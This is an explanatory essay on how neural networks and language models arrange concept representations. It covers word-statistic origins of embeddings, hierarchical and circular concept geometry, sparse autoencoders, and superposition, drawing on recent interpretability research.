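In the theory, training avoids this outcome because it starts from small random weights, which leads to a solution with nearly the smallest possible weights. In the four-item example, the squares of all the weights in that solution add up to 12.8, compared with at least 13.9 when each item has its own unit. The difference is only about 8%, so the preference for overlapping representations needn't be strong.

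Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. When both networks started with small weights, their individual units differed, but the similarities between their representations of items were almost identical. When both started with large weights, those similarities differed too, even though the networks computed the same outputs. Correct outputs alone are therefore poor evidence that a network groups concepts by meaning.

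Learning in stages also depends on the hidden layer. A network without one has a single layer of weights and learns all the modes at about the same time, along curves that flatten steadily, so it never passes through a stage in which it separates animals from plants but confuses the canary with the salmon.

### Shared contexts

A language model learns from ordinary text rather than from a table of organisms and their properties, but the way words occur together in text provides similar information. The distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954, holds that these patterns can reveal what words mean.

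Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, puts the hypothesis into practice. It gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a neighbour. The program moves through a text with a window a few words wide. When "cup" appears near "coffee", it increases the dot product of the current-word vector for "coffee" and the neighbour vector for "cup", meaning the sum of the products of their entries. It also pairs "coffee" with k words chosen at random and decreases those dot products. If P is the probability of a word or a pair of words, the increases and decreases balance when

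dot product = ln[P(coffee, cup) / (P(coffee) × P(cup))] − ln k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and about 2.3 if they do so ten times as often. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) credits this result to Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. In effect, word2vec factorises a huge table of PMI values, meaning it finds two smaller tables of vectors whose dot products reproduce the huge table.

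The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" must both have high dot products with the vectors for "cup", "drink" and "hot", and low ones with the vector for "engine". The two vectors therefore have to be similar, even if "coffee" and "tea" never appear in the same sentence.

An exact factorisation would need far more dimensions than word2vec uses in practice, so the vectors can only approximate the table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which parts of the table survive. They simplified word2vec's training objective until they could solve it exactly, and used a single vector for each word in both roles. In the simplest version, training makes the dot product of the vectors for words i and j approach

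M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This quantity is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, about 1.6 for a pair that occurs together ten times as often as that, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together, for which PMI would be minus infinity. Vectors with d dimensions keep only the d strongest patterns in the table of M values. Training adds these patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest, and each grows along an S-shaped curve like those in the canary example.

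Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The model closely matched word2vec both during training and in its final vectors, and its strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics.

The two mechanisms are therefore mathematically very close. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connect them using sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", where the property is the context and the organism is the next word. To predict the next word, the network has to learn which words can follow which contexts, and a table of these has the same structure as the table of organisms and properties. Their two-layer transformer separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data and learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

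Words that are associated but differ in meaning can also get similar representations, because they appear in similar contexts. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves that when documents mix several topics, words with similar links to those topics receive similar embeddings. "Coffee" and "cup" could both belong to a topic about cafés, so their vectors could be close.

### Deriving shapes from word statistics

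If word statistics determine the vectors, regularities in those statistics should determine how the vectors are arranged. Recent theoretical work has derived several familiar arrangements from such regularities.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine. They assume that each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words occur together. Taking the logarithm, as PMI does, turns this product into a sum, so each word's vector is also a sum, with one part for each attribute. Pairs of words that differ only in the same single attribute are then the same step apart, which produces the parallelogram of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". This may explain why concept directions exist.

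Real attributes are not fully independent, but the model still holds under a good deal of noise. It also explains why, in earlier experiments, analogies still worked after researchers removed from the text every pair of words that illustrated the relation. Many other words have the attributes involved, and their statistics are enough to preserve the direction.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, compared how often words occur together in text with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. The excess of co-occurrence over chance falls as the distance grows, and in their fitted exponential curve each extra step reduces it to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that, for an idealised tree, this decline makes the strongest patterns separate broad branches first and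 finer ones later. Word2vec embeddings and the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words both fit this prediction much better than shuffled versions do.

Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This matters for premise 2 because a network could have a neat hierarchy without ever using its categories as categories. But capturing the statistics of words is part of the function of a model that predicts words. Their result is evidence against a special mechanism for hierarchies, but it does not show whether later layers use the hierarchy.

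The strongest evidence that indirect contexts matter comes from an experiment with the names of the months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and proved that this pattern places the months' vectors around a circle. They took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in Wikipedia, deleted every entry for a pair of months, and computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the correct order.

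The order of the months can be recovered because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to reveal the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not reveal it. The experiment shows that a relation between concepts can persist even when it isn't stated directly in the data. However, it changed the statistics of a word-embedding model, so a large language model trained on altered text might behave differently.

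### Opposites in similar contexts

If shared contexts make vectors similar, opposites that appear in similar contexts should also have similar vectors. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the contexts are identical, so training tends to bring the vectors for "hot" and "cold" together. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), opposites can have cosine similarities as high as those of synonyms, and the problem persists in transformer embeddings.

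A network can give two words representations with high cosine similarity and still distinguish between them. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes antonyms as words that share a domain, such as temperature, but have opposite positions on one axis. Suppose "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (3, −1). The first number represents temperature as a subject, and the second represents which end of the scale the word refers to. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but the sign of the second number still distinguishes them.

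Language models seem to contain distinctions of this kind. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity barely separated synonyms from antonyms. In the model Pythia, the two groups differed modestly in the input embeddings, but the difference vanished in later layers. Linear probes, however, detected antonymy even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they worked on words in prompts that supplied context, while the cosines came from words without those prompts. Still, the result fits the toy example, in which a small difference in one direction has little effect on the overall angle.

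*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models perform poorly on synonymy and treats this as evidence against the usual distributional hypothesis. The findings do count against a strong version of the hypothesis, that shared contexts show that words have the same meaning. They fit much better with a weaker version, that shared contexts show that words are related in some way.

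If these mechanisms are right, a different training objective should produce a different arrangement of representations. In the canary example, suppose we keep the same organisms but replace the two kingdom properties with one that the canary shares with the rose and another that the salmon shares with the oak. The singular values stay the same, but the trained network now gives the canary a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the rose and only 0.14 with the salmon.

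Counter-fitting, a method that Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes a similar change to real word vectors. It adjusts trained embeddings to draw listed synonyms together and push listed antonyms apart. This works because the new objective penalises the confusion directly, but someone has to supply the lists. Changing the objective in other ways may not help. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* notes that antonyms remain a problem even for transformers trained on large collections of matching texts, perhaps because a text about hot water and a text about cold water are often both relevant to the same search.

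Comparisons between existing language models are harder to interpret because the models differ in more than their training objectives. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* suggests that differing objectives may explain why ModernBERT, LLaDA and LLaMA represent some relations differently, but a controlled test would have to train the same architecture on the same text and change only the objective. Training on the outcomes of actions would be particularly relevant to test, because hot and cold water affect a hand differently even though their names fit the same sentences.

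### From simple theories to transformers

The canary network differs from a transformer in ways that affect the result. It has no thresholds, so it can compute only linear functions of its inputs, and the exact solution assumes that those inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Saxe and colleagues note that it can't explain, among other things, computations that depend on context or how items are matched to their roles in events. A canary always has the same properties in their table, but a transformer processes words whose meaning can change with context.

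Recent papers have begun to relax some of these restrictions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to networks with thresholds by analysing them in terms of linear modules. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) proves a more general theorem that includes the solutions for linear networks as a special case. Learning again splits into independent S-shaped curves, but only when the data allows the network to learn each mode without disturbing the others, a condition that text probably doesn't meet exactly.

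The theory of next-token prediction also has gaps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, while real models have far fewer. They also treat each context's vector as freely adjustable during training, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the preceding words. Their proof that models learn stronger patterns first applies to squared error. Language models normally train with cross-entropy, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct word, and the evidence that they learn in the same order comes from experiments.

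The simpler theories may still work so well partly because language models appear to learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the later, context-dependent computations build on an arrangement already learned from pairs of words. Their example is "May", which can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the months' representations form a better circle as they pass through the layers. Pairwise statistics predict the circle, but no current theory derives how a transformer learns to use the rest of the sentence to place "May" on it.

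## How categories, hierarchies and continuous quantities are arranged

A network that clusters cats, eagles and trout together may also need to represent that a cat is a mammal, that a mammal is an animal, and that Tuesday comes after Monday. Researchers have proposed a specific geometric arrangement for each of these relations, and some proposals have held up better than others in control experiments.

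### Parents at right angles to their children's differences

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it predicts the next word. At that step, the model has one vector for the text so far and an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its output vector and the text's vector, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. They define a vector as representing "animal" if adding it to the text's vector makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the odds of a mammal against a bird. A vector that changed those odds would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

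This requirement leads to right angles. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 1) for dog, (1, −1) for robin and (0, 0) for car, and the concept vectors are (1, 0) for animal, (1, 1) for mammal and (1, −1) for bird. The animal vector is then at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, (0, 2). Adding the animal vector raises the scores of dog and robin by 1 and leaves car's unchanged. Dog becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to car, while the odds of dog against robin stay the same. If the animal vector were (1, 0.5) instead, adding it would raise dog's score by 1.5 and robin's by only 0.5, so it would also favour mammals over birds.

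In this example, the steps from bird to mammal, (0, 2), and from animal to mammal, (0, 1), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that both relations hold for any parent concept and its children, as long as vectors that meet their definition exist. The step from plant to animal must also be perpendicular to the step from bird to mammal.

The theory requires the mammal vector to equal the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Two unrelated vectors don't have this property. If the "animal" and "mammal" vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the difference vector (mammal minus animal) would have a cosine of −0.71 with the animal vector instead of the required 0.

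A category with members such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides. It contains every weighted average of the members' vectors, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Two members give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. In the toy example, the segment between mammal and bird runs from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The first number is 1 everywhere on it, so every mixture of mammal and bird is equally an animal.

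In this example, the mammal and bird vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with animal but 0 with each other, because their opposite second numbers exactly offset their shared first number. Two concepts in the same category can therefore both contain its vector without being close by the usual measure. What a later unit learned about mammals would apply to birds only if the unit read the animal part separately.

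To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet and looked for them in the output vectors of Gemma-2B. They first whitened these vectors by subtracting the average and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for a concept's members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0.

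They also report that adding a vector for a parent contrast, such as plant to animal, hardly changed the scores within child pairs. At the output layer, the change in a score is a dot product with the added vector. Although the test resembles a steering experiment, it therefore measures the same angles again and is not separate evidence that the network uses them.

### Right angles that appear by default

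*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the pattern is close to inevitable. Repeating the analysis with five nonsense categories, each made up of random objects, produced similar right angles and polytopes. So did replacing the trained output vectors with random ones. Whitening makes vectors as close to perpendicular as possible, and exactly perpendicular if there are no more words than dimensions. Gemma-2B has far more words than dimensions, but random directions in its 2,048-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of only 0.022. Polytopes are just as easy to get, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside a shape with a few corners.

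The critics also found that words for joy scored about 0 on the direction for sadness, when opposites should score below 0. Park, the original paper's lead author, replied that they had never estimated a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with the difference between the two, far from the 0 that a right angle would give.

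Park conceded, though, that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added some. One of them revealed a further problem, which is that the estimated vectors pass the test even for invented categories, because the parent's word list includes the child's. For example, an invented child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its invented parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The team therefore estimated parents and children from separate sets of words, after which the real hierarchy kept its right angles but the shuffled one did not.

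That is fairly good evidence that the mammal vector contains an animal component that extends to other animal words. The polytopes have less support. Park defended them by arguing that they follow from the definition of a concept vector, and that in practice words scatter somewhat around the corners.

According to Nava and Wyart, word statistics are enough to produce approximate right angles, so clean steering need not be the reason for them. Their theory also implies that principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, can obscure a hierarchy. In a symmetrical tree, splits at the same level are equally strong, so the analysis can return any mixture of them. It might find a direction that separates birds and flowers from fish and trees, even though neither pair is a sensible category and the hierarchy is intact.

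Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, also propose polytopes, based on how attention works in a vision model called DINOv2. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so the output lies within the polytope whose corners are those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of several heads. A patch of an image might be a mixture near the "rabbit" corner among animals plus a mixture near the "brown" corner among colours. In this picture a concept is a region around a landmark, and pushing an activation too far in the rabbit direction would take it out of the region without making it more rabbit-like. Fel and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis. One reason they propose it is that the 32,000 features they extracted from the model overlap more than nearly perpendicular directions should.

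### Reading and changing a concept's parent

Output vectors exist only for single tokens and only at the end of the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) looked in earlier layers for hierarchies of concepts, including those whose names take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. The study covered two Llama and two Qwen3 models in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

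Their method learns a map from a child's representation to its parent's. In a prompt about Tokyo being part of Japan, the child's representation is the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and the parent's is the average activation over "Japan" in a later one. The computation between them is complicated, but its response to small changes is nearly linear. The researchers calculated this linear response for each training example and averaged the results, which gave

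parent activation ≈ W × child activation + b

They then ran the map backwards, keeping only its strongest components, to turn the representation of Japan into a "part of Japan" direction in the space of child activations. Tokyo's activation should have a higher dot product with this direction than with the "part of France" direction.

Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others, to check that the maps had not just memorised the places they were fitted on. For locations, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting and Asia and Africa for testing. They tested only facts that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice format.

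In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct parent's direction scored highest in 75% of cases. A standard linear classifier reached 55%, even though its training data included some of the test examples, and averaging each parent's children gave 40%. Shuffling the parents' labels within each level of the hierarchy reduced accuracy to below 2% in all four models. The map therefore captures which parent goes with which child, as well as the difference between narrow and broad concepts.

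To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for Paris at every layer and added the one for Germany. They counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". This happened in 56% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. The random baseline is easy to beat, because a random change would have to make one particular wrong answer more probable than the right one, which the model already favours. The linear classifier's directions are a tougher comparison, and they succeeded in 35% of cases. This measure compares the new parent only with the old one. Among all the answer choices, the new parent came first in 31% of cases after the edit, up from 1%.

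The results vary a great deal by domain and model. On the facts that all four models knew, the two larger models scored as follows:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: correct parent read | Llama 3.1 8B: steering success | Qwen3 14B: correct parent read | Qwen3 14B: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
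| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The researchers could read an organism's parent from Qwen3 14B's activations slightly better than from Llama's, but could change Qwen's answer less than a quarter as often. Two models with very similar decoding scores can therefore differ widely in how much they use the information a probe finds.

### The same shape in different places

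Sakata and colleagues also asked whether the hierarchies share a common set of directions. Using a single map for all domains and levels in Llama 3.1 8B, they could read the correct parent in 66% of cases, but steering succeeded in only 36%. Giving each domain its own map raised these figures to 72% and 51%. With a map fitted on one domain, they could often read parents in another reasonably well, but steering success dropped sharply and almost vanished for some pairs of domains. The directions that affect the output seem to lie in a different subspace for each domain. Both reading and steering worked best with about 150 to 250 of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

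The subspaces nevertheless appear to have similar internal structures. The researchers compared domains with no members in common using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point in a cloud and records the sizes at which the balls join into groups and form loops. These records differed by 1.88 on average between two hierarchical domains, and by 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. This doesn't prove that hierarchy causes the resemblance, because the baselines were random vectors and ordinary texts, which differ from the concept vectors in more than their lack of a hierarchy.

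Even if two hierarchies had the same shape, that would do little for generalisation, because their subspaces could still be perpendicular. What a later unit learns about golfers and athletes won't carry over to whales and mammals just because the two hierarchies are shaped alike.

If the vector for a narrow concept contains the vector for a broader one, changing a concept's parent should also change any higher levels that differ. Sakata and colleagues tested this by steering only the direct parent and then asking the model about each higher level. Moving a place from Japan to China should leave Eastern Asia and Asia unchanged, and in Llama 3.1 8B the shared ancestors stayed the same after such edits 85% of the time. Moving it from Japan to France should change all three levels. After edits of this kind, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in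 56% and the new continent in 63%.

One edit that worked at every level moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, after which the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. On average, though, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, which doesn't fit a process in which the model first changes the country and then works out the rest. A likelier explanation is that the direction for Morocco already contains a good deal of "Africa", and that the broad part is easier to shift than the narrow one. The high survival rate of shared ancestors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the simple averaging method preserved them slightly better still and was the worst at changing anything.

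### Days of the week on a circle

No single direction can represent the days of the week properly. If "one day later" meant adding a fixed vector, seven additions would end far from the starting point, when they should lead back to it. A circle solves the problem. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k can have the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43), and "two days later" is a turn of 103 degrees from any starting day. The cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions in this plane, although both are days of the week.

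*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. To decide whether a circle is one feature or two, the paper defines a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while breeds of dog might never be active together, since a dog has only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both active.

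To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

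GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a network that arranges concepts in an orderly way may not be able to use that arrangement. The interventions show that Mistral reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds days by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, in which Llama represents cyclic concepts on a circle but adds in ordinary base 10.

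### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Circles are easy to miss with sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features. Two coordinates are enough to describe every point on a circle, but a dictionary that used them would need two active features for almost every day of the week. Training penalises active features, so it favours having many features that each cover a small stretch of the circle, because one is then usually enough. A dictionary can thus contain separate features for Monday and Thursday with no sign that they belong to the same circle.

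An autoencoder can in principle capture a curve with either a small group of features that together span it or many features that tile it. Trained autoencoders tend to mix the two approaches and do neither very well. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping dictionary features with high cosine similarity and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on their measure of irreducibility.

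In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the clusters for months, weekdays and chemical elements in three small models before and after an autoencoder encoded them. In seven of the nine combinations of model and concept, the average cluster broke into more separate pieces. The exact counts deserve little weight because the researchers first compressed the data with UMAP.

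These difficulties affect any attempt to judge relatedness from autoencoder features. Two features might have a low cosine similarity because their concepts are unrelated or because the features cover distant parts of one curve, and one can't tell which from the features alone.

### A ring with nothing between the days

The activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle, but they could be separate points or parts of a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues suspected that the ring might be continuous, because "very early on Tuesday" moved Tuesday's activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. A continuous ring would represent time itself, with noon on Tuesday at one point and midnight halfway to noon on Wednesday.

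Gupta and colleagues tested this idea and found strong evidence against it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined each day of the week with 22 clock times. The activations shifted around the ring with the time by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

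They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway towards the next day's. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction outside the ring, which separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day along this direction rather than around the ring.

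Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For a prompt in which a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is better understood as seven spokes. This experiment is less conclusive than the others, because part of the effect comes from the scores of the weekday names, and nobody fully understands why small changes have little effect in some regions of activation space.

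Weekdays are also unusually discrete. Researchers have reported a helix for numbers and an arrangement of colours that resembles human perception, and these quantities might vary continuously, unlike weekdays. For weekdays, at least, the smooth curve through the points comes from the analysis rather than the network. This matters for steering because an activation halfway between two concepts may not represent anything halfway in meaning.

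### How context moves concepts

A word's activation depends on the text before it, so the same concept can appear in different places. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a day of the week, and found that activations for the same day were widely scattered. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23. Most of the scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together, so the days' positions relative to one another were much more stable than their absolute positions.

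Across a wider vocabulary, context moves some concepts more than others. The pattern of movement depends partly on meaning, with concrete words, for example, behaving differently from abstract ones. Different families of language models partly share this pattern, enough that the movements of some concepts in one model help predict the movements of other concepts in another.

A prompt can also rearrange concepts relative to each other. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. Although the prompt never mentioned a grid, the words' average activations in the later layers came to form one as the list grew longer. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a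 ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6 but were on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

The researchers tracked the change with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours on the grid. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a permitted next word. Copying each word's earlier neighbours from the prompt couldn't explain how the accuracy rose. In a preliminary test, altering the activations along the main directions of the new arrangement affected the predictions.

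Some of the grid could arise simply because an attention layer mixes each word's activation with that of the word before it. The word just before "apple" in the list is always one of its neighbours, so this mixing would make neighbours' activations more alike even if the network didn't represent the grid as a whole. The experiment still weakens the assumption that a concept's neighbours are fixed once training ends. If a prompt presented a key and a crowbar as alternatives, their representations might become more similar within that prompt.

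A new arrangement doesn't always replace the learned one, however. Park, Lee and colleagues repeated the ring experiment with the days of the week in a scrambled order. The calendar ring remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still predicted the next day according to the scrambled order. A plot of only the first two directions would have shown the calendar ring and missed the one that matched the model's predictions.

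## Whether neurons group related concepts or unrelated ones

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a neuron that responds strongly both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, premise 1 needs a qualification. Related concepts could still have similar activations overall, but many individual neurons would also respond to unrelated concepts. Some of what a later layer learned about cats would then carry over to cars.

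The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, which implies that the grouping is arbitrary. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped popularise that explanation argued that it was mostly wrong and that concepts sharing a neuron are nearly always related in some way.

### Three features in two dimensions

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated concepts, without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, cats in the direction (1, 1) and cars in the direction (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. If the layer represented three features, it would be in superposition, and no rotation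 could give each feature its own axis.

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. A case with three features and two numbers is small enough to work out by hand. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

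The network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To estimate each feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and replaces negative results with 0. If only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the estimates are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, the directions cancel and all the estimates are 0.

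Alternatively, the network could give A and B perpendicular directions and ignore C, which causes an error whenever C is present. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the average squared errors are

sharing: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

ignoring C: p

When each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.00015, about 66 times lower than the 0.01 from ignoring C. Sharing works well here because rare features are rarely present together. If each feature is present half the time, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp transition between storing features in superposition and not doing so, and their trained networks arranged features in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

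This calculation depends only on how often A, B and C are present together, not on what they mean. Related things, such as coffee and cups, are often present together, so the best concepts to group are largely unrelated. Grouping concepts could also produce false generalisation. If training raises a later unit's score for A by adding A's direction to the unit's weights, the scores for B and C fall by half as much, although the network has learned nothing about either. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks.

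### Feature splitting and absorption

If neurons mix features arbitrarily, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Sparse autoencoders became the standard way to do this. In the example above, an autoencoder with three dictionary entries could recover A, B and C, because almost every input would need only one active entry. For a real layer, researchers usually choose a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has neurons and a training penalty that grows with the features' total activity.

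The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary and the strength of the penalty. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for a general animal concept, (1, 1, 0) for dog and (1, 0, 1) for wolf. A small dictionary might have a single entry for canines, pointing halfway between dog and wolf, which recovers three quarters of the squared length of each. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each and recover both exactly. Researchers use the term feature splitting when one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. The narrow features are often neighbours, and here they have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is one reason to expect clusters among autoencoder features. Feature splitting also means that the number of features in a layer depends on how finely researchers choose to divide them.

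Feature absorption is more troublesome. An autoencoder could represent dog as one unit of the animal direction plus one unit of (0, 1, 0), for a total activity of 2. A single entry of length 1 pointing along (1, 1, 0) can represent the same vector with an activity of only 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The animal feature then stays inactive on texts about dogs, even though the dog vector still contains the animal direction. A researcher who labelled the feature "animals" would find that it activates for many animals but, for no apparent reason, not for dogs.

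Absorption can hide the kind of overlap that premise 1 is about. If "dog" and "wolf" each have their own feature, the two words activate no feature in common, so comparing lists of active features would make them look unrelated even though their vectors overlap. Absorption might also partly explain the earlier result that some features for "shovel" disappear when the shovel is yellow, since a more specific feature could have replaced them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

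### "Recursive generalization"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most of this unmixing was unnecessary. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-authored the 2020 paper that presented the best-known evidence for superposition. In his essay, which he describes as informal research and a working hypothesis, he argues that a neuron usually starts with one job and grows offshoots from it, which then grow offshoots of their own. He calls this "recursive generalization", and he thinks networks don't usually combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons.

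His clearest example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself", but someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture.

The example also shows that a chain of related steps can link concepts that are far apart in meaning. "Do it yourself" is related to "diy", and "diy" to "iy", but "do it yourself" is unrelated to most other words that contain "iy". If Cammarata is right about how neurons grow, a neuron's history explains its contents, but those contents need not be close in meaning.

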